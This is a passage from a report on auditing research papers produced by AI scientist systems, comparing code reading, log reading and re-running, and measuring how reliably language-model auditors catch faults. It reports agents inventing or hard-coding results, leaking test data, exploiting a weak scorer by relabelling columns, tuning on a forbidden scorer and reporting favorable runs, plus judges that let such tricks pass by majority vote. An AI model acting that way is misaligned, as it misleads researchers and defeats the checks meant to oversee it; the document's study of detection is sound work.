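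Outright invention of results now seems uncommon in the strongest models. Lee and colleagues found hard-coded results in two of the 135 papers, one from Kimi K3 and one from GLM-5.3. The press account wrongly reported two from each. In the 800 runs, Fei and colleagues found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max. Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight agents.

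Claude Opus 4.8 did well at avoiding invented results in one study, but 12 of its 15 papers in the other had numbers that contradicted the records. A number can be wrong without being invented, for example if it comes from an outdated run. The tasks and judges also differed, so comparing these figures with the 80% in *MLR-Bench* does not measure progress.

### What would a reader of the paper have found?

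None of these trace studies gave auditors the papers alone and counted what they missed. The closest comparison is between two versions of Fei and colleagues' judge. With only the transcript of a run, a single call to Claude Opus 5 found 63.5% of the failures that experts had labelled. The full judge, which also had the code, data files and reports, found 80.7%. It also had detailed instructions and could run code, so the files may account for only part of the gain. Even the weaker version had much more information than a reader of the paper would.

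Fei and colleagues argue that evaluators can't detect unsupported claims from the final report alone. This is true of the invented catalog, which received full marks from an automatic grader that never compared the report with the code, but it isn't true of all their cases. In one, an agent advertised a 9.8-fold improvement in detecting objects, but the score had risen only from 0.015 to 0.150 on a scale that goes up to 1. The agent acknowledged that both values were low, and any reader who knew the scale could see that neither detector worked.

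The submitted files may not give a full account of the failures either. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files or records. The required records included a plan written before the final tests and a list of attempted work. An auditor would need these to notice that an experiment was missing.

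## What do reading code, reading logs and re-running each catch?

An auditor who has the artifacts can read the code to see what the program would compute, read the logs to see what the system recorded when the program ran, or re-run the code to see whether it reproduces the number in the paper.

A result such as "our method scores 91.2% on this dataset" contains two claims. The first is that a program carries out the described method on the described data, which an auditor can test by reading the code. The second is that this program outputs 91.2%, and checking that requires re-running it. The auditor also needs the logs to see how many other programs the system tried and which program produced the number in the paper, because a successful re-run doesn't show either.

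Reading code also does not show which settings the system used. *SciCoQA* (2026), which defines the task of finding mismatches between a paper and its code, counts three kinds of mismatch: the code does something different from the paper, the code has an important step that the paper omits, or the paper describes a step that the code lacks. It excludes ordinary bugs, as well as default settings that differ from the paper's if a user can enter the paper's values when starting the program. This rule is reasonable for judging code, but it means the code can match the paper even if the system ran with different values. A log would normally record the values used.

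### 188 repositories from one system

Shen and colleagues, whose set of 188 repositories was mentioned at the start, combined code reading with re-execution. The repositories came from AutoSOTA, which does a narrower job than most AI scientist systems. It takes a published machine-learning paper and its code, gets the code running, and changes it until it beats the paper's score. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoSOTA* that the system improved models for 105 papers, at about five hours per paper. Each repository should contain the agent's report, the code and the results.

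Shen and colleagues could not audit 92 of the repositories: the 79 mentioned earlier that lacked a dataset or trained model, ten without source code and three without the report. AutoSOTA needed data and models for its own experiments, so most of the files missing from those 79 repositories presumably existed at some point. Li and colleagues had also favored papers with public code and manageable running costs. Repositories from a less selective project would probably be harder to audit.

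For the other 96, three Claude models searched the code for possible faults, and three of the researchers checked every candidate and also inspected the repositories where the models had found nothing. Of the 96, 28 had at least one fault visible in the code.

| Fault visible in the code | Count |
|---|---|
| Main steps differ substantially from the description | 10 |
| Data leakage | 7 |
| Settings in the report are missing from the code or replaced by arbitrary values | 4 |
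| Described method or component is missing | 4 |
| Component exists but the program never uses it | 1 |
| Reported numbers typed into the code | 1 |
| Invented or heavily cut dataset | 0 |
| Other, such as missing dependencies or exposed passwords | 6 |

The seven specific kinds of fault total only 27, so at least one of the 28 repositories is included because of a lesser problem from the last row.

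The seven cases of leakage are the most worrying, because AutoSOTA has a supervising agent that is supposed to block gains from leakage. Shen and colleagues also count it as leakage if test labels influence the choice of a random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). A system that keeps changing code until a score improves could easily choose a seed this way.

Researchers may also have introduced some of the faults, because AutoSOTA edits code that they wrote. Shen and colleagues don't separate the original faults from the ones the agent added. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) examined AutoSOTA's changes to five papers and found that each was a configuration edit of at most a few lines. They built a competing system, so they had an interest in this finding. If it is typical, though, people wrote most of the code in these repositories.

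The 29% fault rate applies only to the repositories that could be audited. The rate for all 188 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 92 had a code fault, to 64%, if all of them did.

### Eight reproduced with faults, 43 clean but not reproduced

The reported scores came back in 33 of the 96 repositories, and 25 of these also had no code faults. The other figures follow by subtraction:

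| | Score reproduced | Score not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the code | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| No fault found in the code | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

An auditor who only re-ran the code would accept 33 repositories, eight of them faulty. One who only read the code would accept 68, including 43 where re-running the code did not reproduce the reported score.

In this sample, a successful re-run was also little evidence that the code was sound. The code was faulty in 24% of the repositories whose scores were reproduced and in 32% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.4).

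Re-running faulty code reproduces its faults. If test rows are in the training data, they will still be there on the second run, and a program that prints a number typed into its code will print it again. *Position* (2026), which argues for making papers easier to verify, therefore proposes that a server re-run the code while a language model checks it for typed-in results, lookup tables and similar shortcuts.

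Re-running code can also reproduce a number when the reported explanation for it is wrong. One AutoSOTA report claimed to have cut the error in estimating treatment effects from 0.1829 to 0.1539 by giving the model a new input, the estimated probability that a person receives the treatment. But the evaluation code used a different technique. The lower error might well be real, but a researcher who adopted the reported method would be using one that had not been tested.

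Nam and colleagues found the same pattern in their own system, ScientistTwo. They switched off the agents that correct its papers and audited the 50 papers it then produced. The audit reproduced all 50 scores, but 11 papers described a method that didn't match the code. With the agents on, they dropped one paper because its code broke the task's rules, and the other 49 passed both checks. The agents fixed the mismatches by rewriting the method sections, which is a good use of an audit. But the perfect result is weak evidence about other kinds of fault, because the agents had already corrected the papers for the kinds the audit looks for.

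Reading code can't show whether a score is right, because few people can look at a training program and predict whether it will reach 91.2% or 89.7%. The scores reported in the 43 clean repositories may still be correct.

### Blocked or contradicted?

A re-run contradicts a paper if the auditor carries out the described experiment and gets a clearly different result. If the auditor can't carry it out, because a file is missing or the computation would take too long, the re-run is blocked. A blocked re-run leaves the reported number unconfirmed but gives little reason to think it is wrong.

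Shen and colleagues use four labels: matched, mismatched, blocked and not reproduced. Their main analysis combines the last three, since none of them supports the paper's claim. They don't report separate counts, so the 63 failures can't be divided into scores that were wrong and scores that nobody could check. ReAgent, their auditing system, completed an experiment in 73 of the 96 repositories, so it had no finished run to judge in the other 23.

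An auditor could easily mistake a blocked re-run for a contradicted result. In one case, a report gave an image-quality score of 32.24 and ReAgent got 30.66, but ReAgent had been able to run only the final evaluation step. The step that generates the images had failed because the file that should have held the trained model was a web page saved under the model's name. ReAgent labelled the result blocked. If it had compared only the two scores, it would have concluded that the report overstated its score.

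*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* gives counts for a similar distinction. Agents checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference, with up to 30 minutes for each. They recorded whether the code produced new output and separately judged whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything.

| | Authors needed to act | No action needed | Total |
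|---|---|---|---|
| Code produced output | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Code did not produce output | 17 | 68 | 85 |

Most of the runs failed, but the conference asked the authors for something in only a fifth of those cases. The authors had already filled in a checklist where they could declare that data were private or that an experiment took too long to repeat. "No action needed" means only that the conference had nothing to ask of the authors, so many of those 68 results remain unconfirmed.

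Reading the code can still reveal problems when an experiment can't be run. In one case, the authors estimated that an experiment would take five hours, far beyond the limit. The agent read the code anyway and found that its core was missing, which was a good reason to contact the authors.

An apparent contradiction can also be the auditor's mistake. The same paper describes how the organizers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions initiative claimed that a published result was incorrect, then withdrew the claim after finding that their reproduction had compared running times in different units.

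Auditors also often fail because they lack skill. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent reproduced 41% of machine-learning papers when it had the code, data and trained model, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 12% when there was no code. Many of these failures were probably the agent's, since it is hard to believe that 59% of papers with everything released are wrong. Some of the papers may still be wrong, and those without code may be less reliable to begin with. Because the agent may be at fault, a failed re-run by an agent should count for much less than a successful one.

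### Google's audit of 75 papers

The audits so far covered one research system or one conference. A May 2026 study by Meng and colleagues compared five systems on the same five optimization problems from computing, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud servers. They call their procedure the Chain-of-Evidence audit, after the principle that each claim should lead back to a recorded source. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each attempted every problem three times, producing 15 papers per system.

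The audit has four checks. For the score check, the auditors run the submitted program on the official scorer and compare the result with the paper. Some scores vary between runs, so they repeat the scoring five times and allow a difference of

tolerance = max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

where s̄ is the average of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the paper can report anything from 98.5 to 101.5.

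The rule check looks for code that breaks the task's rules, for example by storing answers to known test cases. For the reference check, a program searches four scholarly databases for every cited work. The method check compares the paper's method section with the code and ignores harmless simplifications. Language models do the rule and method checks by majority vote.

| System | Scores that match | Papers with rule violations | Invented references | Methods that match the code |
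|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score column excludes one task because its score depends partly on how fast the auditor's computer is.

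DeepScientist again shows that scores and methods can fail separately, since 11 of its 12 scores matched but only five of its 15 method sections did. In an extreme case, an AutoResearchClaw paper on scheduling database transactions reported a score of 3,311, about 3% above the re-run average of 3,214 and just outside the tolerance. But the code had none of the three techniques the paper described: a compact way of encoding conflicts, a fast approximation of the cost and a special placement for the most contested transactions.

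A few method mismatches may be less serious than they look. One DeepScientist paper described a search over 27 generations guided by a language model, but the submitted program was a fixed procedure that never called one. The search may be fabricated, or the system may have run it and submitted only the winning program, which would contain no sign of the search. The trace could show which happened, but the method check compares only the paper and the code.

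The reference check tests whether a cited paper exists, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. All three invented references from AutoResearchClaw are the same entry, which came from a list built into the system and gives a real paper the wrong title.

### How far to trust the comparison

The auditors built ScientistOne, the system with the best results, and designed it around the same standard as the audit. It links claims to their sources while writing and discards solutions flagged for breaking the rules. Its results show that a system built to meet this standard can largely do so, but they are weaker evidence that its papers are more trustworthy in ways the audit doesn't cover.

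One of ScientistOne's programs also contained an exploit that the table doesn't count. The task was to rearrange a data table so that consecutive rows begin with the same text, which lets a language model reuse earlier work. The program ordered the columns differently for different groups of rows, then gave them all the original column names, so some values ended up under the wrong heading. The official scorer checked only the number of rows and characters, so it accepted the result. One of the five judging models flagged the problem, but the paper passed by majority vote. Meng and colleagues disclose this in a footnote.

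Two other systems used the same trick. DeepScientist's version scored 0.697, and the auditors got the same score when they re-ran the code. Re-running code with the same scorer can't catch this kind of trick, but someone who reads the code and understands the purpose of the task can.

The results for The AI Scientist v2 need more caution. It was designed to train machine-learning models, and in most early runs it trained neural networks instead of solving the assigned problems. Meng and colleagues rewrote its goals and 14 passages in its prompts. They also added the official scorer to its starting code, but its instructions still told it to try multiple settings. In ten of the 15 runs, it used the scorer to tune its own program, which the task rules forbid. The judging models also counted tuning code in the submitted files as a mismatch with the paper. Meng and colleagues attribute most of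 the rule violations and some of the method mismatches to the poor fit between the system and the tasks, and advise readers to leave it out of comparisons on those two checks.

### Where the wrong scores came from

A re-run can reveal that a score is wrong, but auditors usually need the logs to explain the error. Meng and colleagues investigated all seven score mismatches from The AI Scientist v2 by hand. In four, the paper's score and the submitted program came from different stages of the research. For example, one submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39. The auditors found 25.39 in a summary file, as the score from an experiment run with one component of the method removed.

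Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, because the model that wrote the paper had results from all four stages and reported the most favorable one. That explanation doesn't fit all four cases, since in one the paper's score was 4.7% lower than the program's on a task where higher is better. A model that mixed up the programs' scores would produce errors in both directions.

The auditors' own changes may have contributed to the score mismatches. The AI Scientist v2 normally lets a language model choose its best program, but the auditors replaced this with a rule that picks the highest score across all stages. According to an appendix, the paper and the submitted program therefore came from different experiments in all 15 runs. Meng and colleagues still consider the score check valid, though that difference could cause a score mismatch by itself. The appendix is also hard to reconcile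 with the example, because a rule that picks the highest score should not have picked 22.79 over 25.39. The four cases are good evidence that logs can identify the source of a number, but weaker evidence that the unmodified system takes scores from the wrong stage.

In two more of the seven cases, the same program gave different scores because it tuned its settings only if an environment variable (a value that programs can read from the operating system) was absent. The variable was absent during the research and present during the audit, so in one case the score fell from 26.26 to 22.34. The variable's name, `_ADRS_EVAL_GUARD`, contains the name of the benchmark, so it probably came from the scoring code that the auditors had added. The original score was real, but nobody could have reproduced it without knowing about the variable. In the last of the seven cases, the paper reported a cost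 in dollars, while the scorer gave a combined score.

Some of AutoResearchClaw's mismatches were actually blocked results. Five of its 15 programs needed helper files that were missing from the submission, so they crashed when the auditors ran them. The scorer then returned a fallback score that differed from the paper's, and the table doesn't distinguish these crashes from false claims.

Across all the systems, the auditors confirmed 22 score errors, and 13 of these were plain differences in value. Nine of the 13 were under 5%, small enough to be random variation between runs, but in all nine the paper's score was better than the re-run's. If chance alone made each difference equally likely to go either way, the probability that all nine would favor the paper is 1 in 512. Reporting the best of several runs would produce this pattern. A single re-run can't distinguish that practice from ordinary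 noise, but a log of every attempt could.

### Which record exposes which fault

The table below assumes that the logs cover every attempt and that the auditor re-runs the submitted program without changing it.

| Fault | Reading the code | Reading the logs | Re-running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method differs from the description | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Test data in the training set | Usually | Sometimes, from row counts or opened files | No, the inflated score comes back |
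| Result typed into the program | Yes | Sometimes, if no run produced it | No, the typed number comes back |
| Program exploits the scorer | Yes, if the reader understands the task | Rarely | No, if the auditor uses the same scorer |
| Trimmed or substituted data | Often, but not always which data the program used | Yes, if they include row counts | Only if the program loads different data this time |
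| Settings differ from the paper | Only if the program fixes them | Yes | Only if the score changes |
| Score belongs to another experiment | No | Yes | Finds the mismatch but not its source |
| Paper reports the luckiest of many runs | No | Yes | Sometimes, if a new random seed gives a lower score |
| Described experiment never ran | Only if its code is missing | Yes | Only if the reported number doesn't come back |
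| Missing or broken files | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
| Invented reference | No | No | No, but a database search finds it |

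## How reliable are language models as auditors?

An auditor can find a fault in a log only by opening the right file and understanding it. Few people have time to read all the files an AI scientist system produces, so language models did much of the reading in the audits described so far. In two studies that tested auditor models on whole projects, the best models caught about four in five of the faulty projects. They also flagged roughly a quarter to a third of the sound projects, so where faults are rare, most flags are false alarms.

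### From a sentence to a verdict

ReAgent, the auditing system that Shen and colleagues built, checks a paper claim by claim. An example of a claim is the one result in the invented complaints paper, "Training on shuffled sentences raises test accuracy from 86.8% to 91.2%."

ReAgent starts by turning each claim into a record with fixed fields. For the complaints paper, a simplified record might look like this:

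```
claim:      shuffling sentences raises test accuracy
component:  shuffled copies added to the training data
dataset:    customer complaints, 5,000 test examples
metric:     accuracy
reported:   86.8% -> 91.2%
found in:   abstract, results
```

The record would include the number of test examples from the methods section, in this case 5,000, so the model could look for that many rows in the code.

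Auditing errors can start with misreading the paper. ScientistOne, a system that Meng and colleagues built, checks the numbers in its own drafts against the experiment log. In 15 papers, its checker found 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them to the log. Most of the 12 failures came from misreading the paper, and only two to four were real mismatches. For example, the checker mistook the memory size of a graphics card for an experimental result, and the subscript "k−1" in a formula for the number −1.

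ReAgent then reads the project's overview, its configuration files and the scripts that start the experiments to decide which code is relevant to the claim and should be opened. For the complaints paper, that code should include the function that shuffles sentences and the script that computes accuracy. An auditor that opened only the shuffling function would miss the line that drops 4,500 test examples.

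Next, the system compares the record with the code, looking for missing components, different settings and similar problems. If the claim depends on a result, ReAgent plans a test run and a second agent carries it out. This agent may repair file paths and software settings, but it may not change the method. The cycle repeats until the system has enough evidence or uses up its budget.

The final report links each verdict to the evidence behind it, so a person can check it quickly. Models get some of these links wrong. For *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, a language-model agent described 141 repositories and cited files and lines of code as evidence. Of its 3,547 citations, 3,306 (93%) pointed to a line that exists. An existing line may not support the description, so the researchers also compared some of the descriptions with the source files. The files contradicted none of the 44 descriptions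 of what kind of judge a repository uses to accept results, but contradicted 10 of the 64 descriptions of design patterns.

The researchers accepted a claim that something was missing only if it came with a record of the search, including the version and files searched. Auditor models should follow the same rule, because a component missing from the code is one of the faults they report most readily and one of the hardest to confirm from a single cited line.

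The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested does all of this in one step. Its single prompt contains the paper, the code and the logs, so the model has to find the relevant lines and judge them in the same pass, which gets harder as the logs get longer. However, the prompt can include checks for things that the paper leaves out. The rule about looking for multiple runs, for example, would lead the model to the unreported runs of the complaints classifier. A search that starts from the paper's claims could easily miss them, because the paper contains no claim about the number of runs.

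### ReAgent's accuracy in counts

Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on the 96 AutoSOTA repositories from the previous section, of which 28 had a fault in the code. They compared it with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and with their adaptation of Luo and colleagues' auditor. All three used GPT-5.4.

They report the results as percentages, but these can be turned back into counts. ReAgent's accuracy of 78.13% is 75 correct verdicts out of 96, and its true positive rate of 82.14% is 23 of the 28 faulty repositories. The other 52 correct verdicts must be sound repositories that it passed, so it wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. The same arithmetic works for the other two auditors:

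| Auditor | Faulty repositories caught, of 28 | Sound repositories flagged, of 68 | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 | 66 | 31.3% | 29.8% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 41.7% | 28.8% |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Passing every repository | 0 | 0 | 70.8% | none flagged |

The adapted auditor caught every faulty repository because it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. Codex flagged 68% of the faulty repositories and 69% of the sound ones, so its flags did not distinguish between the two. Passing every repository without inspection would have been more accurate than either auditor.

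ReAgent did much better than Codex with the same model, files and computing environment, so the procedure made the difference. Breaking the paper into claims seems to have helped mainly by preventing false alarms, which fell from 47 to 16. ReAgent's true positive rate is uncertain because only 28 repositories were faulty, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 92%.

The poor result for the adapted auditor says little about the original, which looks for four specific faults and doesn't test whether a paper matches its code. Combining several such checks into one verdict also multiplies false alarms. In the original study, the four checks wrongly flagged 42%, 22%, 29% and 27% of sound projects. If their errors were independent and any one flag counted against a project, the share of sound projects flagged would be

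1 − (0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73) ≈ 0.77

An auditor with these error rates would therefore flag three quarters of sound projects before anyone adapted it to a new task. Some of its flags may point to real problems that Shen and colleagues don't count as faults, such as a badly chosen benchmark.

Studies differ even on what counts as a plain mismatch between paper and code. SciCoQA does not count default settings that a user can change, whereas Shen and colleagues count settings that the code leaves out or fixes at arbitrary values. An auditor model that follows one set of rules will therefore look less reliable under the other. Shen and colleagues, citing SciCoQA, also list weak alignment between prose and code among the known limitations of language models, which would affect any model that checks papers against code.

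The reference labels also have limits. The researchers who confirmed Claude's candidate faults had also built ReAgent. Although they searched for faults themselves too, the list is less likely to include faults that language models tend to overlook. If it omits such faults, the true positive rates in the table are too high, and some of the 16 false alarms may be real faults.

The scoring is also generous, because an auditor gets credit for flagging a faulty repository even if it names the wrong fault. ReAgent flagged 23.5% of the sound repositories. If it raises false alarms equally often in faulty repositories, it would have flagged six or seven of the 28 without finding a real fault.

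ReAgent was better than Codex at judging whether running the code reproduced a reported score. Its verdict matched the human one for 87 repositories, compared with 76 for Codex. One report said that a measure of how well a detector separates two classes rose from 99.31 to 99.42. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42. Codex ran a simplified version to save computing time and concluded that the improvement was unverifiable.

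An audit is complete only if its verdicts on the code and the score are both correct. ReAgent got both right for 68 of the 96 repositories, and Codex did so for 34. Eight repositories had faulty code but reproducible scores, and ReAgent caught seven of them by reading the code.

Codex performs well on some auditing tasks. In *ReproBridge*, its precision was 88.6% when it judged whether a successful reproduction was valid. For that task, it had only one result and one reproduction attempt to examine, whereas Shen and colleagues asked it to find any inconsistency in a whole repository. An error rate measured on one auditing task is therefore a poor guide to another, even for the same product.

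### What happens when faults are rare

Half of the projects in Luo and colleagues' test were faulty. With their auditor's overall true positive rate of 78.3% and false positive rate of 30%, 72% of its flags in such a set are correct. To find the precision for another set of papers, let f be the share that is faulty:

precision = 0.783f / (0.783f + 0.30(1 − f))

If one paper in ten is faulty, about 22% of the papers the auditor flags would be faulty (0.0783 / (0.0783 + 0.27)). Among 1,000 papers, it would flag about 78 of the 100 faulty ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones.

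| Share of papers that are faulty | Correct flags, Luo and colleagues' auditor | Correct flags, ReAgent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 78% |
| 29% | 52% | 59% |
| 10% | 22% | 28% |
| 2% | 5% | 7% |

Catching more faults would barely improve the first auditor's precision. If one paper in ten is faulty, even a true positive rate of 100% would raise precision only to 27%. To reach 80% without catching more faults, the auditor would need to cut its false positive rate from 30% to about 2%.

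A pass from Luo and colleagues' auditor is more informative than a flag. When one paper in ten is faulty, only about 3% of the papers the auditor passes have the fault. The auditor could therefore help people decide which papers to read first, but its flags are far too unreliable to justify rejecting a paper.

Far more than one in ten AI-written papers may have faults. Human reviewers reported integrity problems in 28% of the FARS papers, and 84% of the papers in the Carnegie Mellon study failed their check. These figures combine many kinds of fault, but Luo and colleagues' auditor checks for one kind at a time, and each kind is rarer. Shen and colleagues, for example, found seven cases of data leakage in their 96 repositories, or about 7%. The auditor detects leakage in 83% of the cases that have it and wrongly reports it in 22% of those that don't, so about 23% of its leakage flags would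 be correct in a set like that.

All of these figures hold only if the error rates are the same across sets of papers. The rates probably vary, because natural leakage may be harder to find than planted leakage, and code from a more complicated project gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Five votes on the same exploit

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. To reduce this noise, Meng and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge each program five times and counted a rule violation only if at least three runs flagged one. If each run flags a program with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a majority is

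10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that one run flags the program | Chance that at least three of five do |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

Taking a majority vote across several runs makes a sound program that each run would flag 30% of the time much less likely to be wrongly flagged. But it also makes a faulty program that each run would flag 40% of the time more likely to escape, because voting improves detection only for faults that a single run catches more than half the time.

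Programs from three systems used the column-reordering trick from the previous section. A majority of the five judges flagged AI-Researcher's program, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, so the audit counted one violation instead of three. Together, the three programs received between six and eight of 15 possible votes. If the three programs were equally hard to judge, a majority of five judges would flag the trick between 32% and 56% of the time.

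Meng and colleagues also report what would happen if a single vote were enough to flag a paper. This would add five suspect papers, three from AutoResearchClaw, one from DeepScientist and one from ScientistOne. At least two of the five contain the trick. A one-vote threshold therefore looks better than a majority if a person will examine every suspect paper, but it is too weak if the model's verdict is final.

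### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Running one model repeatedly can't correct a mistake that it makes every time. This is especially worrying when the auditor and the AI scientist system use the same model, because a model that misses a fault while writing a program may also miss it while reading one. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 75 papers that Meng and colleagues audited, and it also judged their code. Human reviewers checked the score errors, rule violations and invented references that the audit flagged, but the team didn't measure how many faults the audit missed. They expect the true failure rate to be higher than the one they report.

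We don't know whether sharing a model made this worse. A test would need models from at least two companies to write papers and audit both sets, to compare each model's misses on its own papers with the other model's misses on the same papers. We can't tell from the three votes on the column trick, because Gemini wrote all three programs and its judges still disagreed about them.

Some evidence on shared mistakes comes from outside AI-written research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They suspected that some of its 50 tasks were themselves broken, for example because the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. They labelled every task by hand and compared their labels with those of two language models and with an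 earlier manual check by Amazon researchers:

| Judge | Tasks flagged as broken | Also broken by hand label, of 25 | False alarms, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon researchers | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The two models come from different companies, but both flagged the same 29 tasks. At most 23 of these can be broken, because GPT-5 caught only 23 broken tasks, so the models shared at least six false alarms. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about four (12 × 9 / 25). The difference is too small to prove that the models share a weakness, but it doesn't support the idea that adding a second company's model would remove most of the false alarms.

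Some of the disputed tasks may be hard to classify. The two human teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the hand labels on ten. The model therefore matched those labels about as often as a second team of people did.

The table is less informative about flaws that both models missed. The models produced a first set of labels before the researchers made the final ones, so the researchers could have missed the same flaws. Shen and colleagues' labels have the same weakness, as does any list that starts with a model's suggestions.

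### An unchecked audit from Agents4Science

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research written by AI agents, published automated code audits of its submissions. Its *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284 lists the auditor as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the date as 14 October 2025. The report does not specify the version of the underlying model or name anyone who checked the findings.

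The submission describes BadScientist, a program that fabricates research papers to test whether AI reviewers accept them. The audit report rates the submission's risk as high and its code as unlikely to reproduce the paper's results. It lists seven "red flags", most with the file and line that support them. It then gives longer notes on the code, questions for the submission's authors and a list of the files the auditor read.

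Three of the seven flags would help a reviewer. The submission contained no results, only a link to another site. It also lacked the code for calculating the paper's acceptance rates and the data for calibrating its AI reviewers.

One of the two flags rated critical is wrong. The auditor claimed that the models "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1" did not exist, and suggested asking whether the names were typos. OpenAI had released all four by August 2025. The audit report refers to what was available "as of January 2025", so the auditor was probably relying on training data that ended before the releases. The auditor repeated the error in the summary, reproducibility assessment and recommendations, so a reader could easily mistake it for several independent findings.

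The other three flags describe things that the auditor itself labeled as expected. It listed the absence of private access keys as a high-impact problem, although publishing them would have been a security risk. It also flagged the instructions for fabricating papers and the use of invented data, which were the purpose of the project.

The citations are accurate enough to make the false finding look well supported. The line the auditor cited contains "gpt-5", but it can't show whether a model of that name exists. A web search would have refuted the finding in a minute, but a person who checked only that each quotation appeared in the code would have approved it.

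The report shows that a detailed audit with exact line numbers can base one of its most serious charges on outdated knowledge. It is a single report from late 2025, so it isn't enough to estimate an error rate for the conference's audits or for newer models. An auditor with web access might avoid this mistake.

### How to check an auditor model

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for analysing agent logs with language models. The principles were written for benchmark tests but transfer easily to research audits.

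The analyst should first decide what the results are for, because this determines which errors matter. Someone looking for a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, should try to miss as few cases as possible, since people can check the few that are flagged. The same applies to an auditor searching a single paper for downloaded test data. Someone estimating how often a fault occurs, such as a conference that wants to publish a leakage rate for all its submissions, needs to control false alarms as well.

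The model also needs the parts of the record required to interpret an action. Some projects forbid downloading files that others allow, so a model that hasn't seen the agent's instructions can't tell whether a download broke the rules. Kirgis and colleagues say that log analysis often fails because this kind of context is missing.

Their third principle is to write a precise decision procedure and test it against human labels. They start with a broad question, read example logs, and use what they find to narrow the question into specific conditions. For τ-Bench, the model had to confirm that the agent had failed the task, that it had followed the airline's policy and that it had reasonably followed the customer's instructions. Only then could it look for a flaw in the task. Each condition removes an ordinary explanation for the failure. A procedure for trimmed test sets could work the same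 way:

1. Find the size of the test set in the task description and in the log of the run behind the reported score. If they match, stop.
2. Look for a disclosure of the smaller size in the paper. If there is one, stop.
3. Check whether the baseline used the same smaller set, then report the fault with the lines that show both sizes.

People should then label a sample of logs that the developers didn't use while writing the procedure, including some that the model flagged and some that it passed. This is hard in practice. Kirgis and colleagues found some of their procedure's patterns in the same 50 tasks they used to compare the models with human labels, so the models might do worse on new tasks.

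The last principle is to compare the labels with the outcomes before drawing conclusions. If agents cheat only in runs that fail anyway, the cheating doesn't inflate their scores. In a research audit, this means checking whether a fault affected the run that the paper reports. A leak in an abandoned experiment is evidence about the agent's behavior, but it doesn't make the published number wrong.

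One objection to checking a model with another model is that the second model needs checking too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behavior in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. This argument is plausible for narrow questions but less convincing for an open-ended search, given that Codex could not separate faulty repositories from sound ones.

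Human confirmation mainly removes false alarms. On τ-Bench, an analyst who trusted GPT-5 would have discarded 35 tasks, including 12 that the researchers considered sound. After checking by hand, the researchers discarded 25. The average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts then rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, a correction that depends on having removed the right tasks. In Meng and colleagues' audit, human reviewers removed a small number of false findings, such as those that flagged real publications the database search had missed.

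People who check only the flagged papers can't find the faulty ones the model missed. In the example of 1,000 papers, if people checked every flag from Luo and colleagues' auditor without making a mistake, they would read 348 papers and clear the 270 sound ones, but the 22 faulty papers that the model didn't flag would still pass.

To estimate how many faulty papers were missed, someone also has to read a random sample of the papers that passed. If 5% of those papers were faulty, the chance of finding no fault in a sample of 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A clean sample of 60 would be fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% are faulty, provided the reader notices any faults. In the DiscoveryAgent trial, reviewers with an hour, the full trace and an AI assistant found only about one in ten planted errors, so a quick look at each paper would not be enough.

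## What does code review in human research teach?

Conferences and journals were checking the code behind human-written papers long before AI scientist systems existed. Their checks are good at finding missing files and programs that crash, but most don't test whether the method is sound. The clearest case of code inspection overturning published results concerned civil war forecasting, and it came from two researchers working outside these schemes.

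### Four established checks

Many computer science conferences run artifact evaluation. After a conference accepts a paper, the authors can send their code and data to a separate committee, which often consists of doctoral students and other junior researchers. Its members install the software, follow the authors' instructions and award badges. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which sponsors many of these conferences, has several badges. Authors can earn the easiest by putting their materials in a public archive. Others require that the materials be complete and working, or that someone else has used them to obtain the paper's main results.

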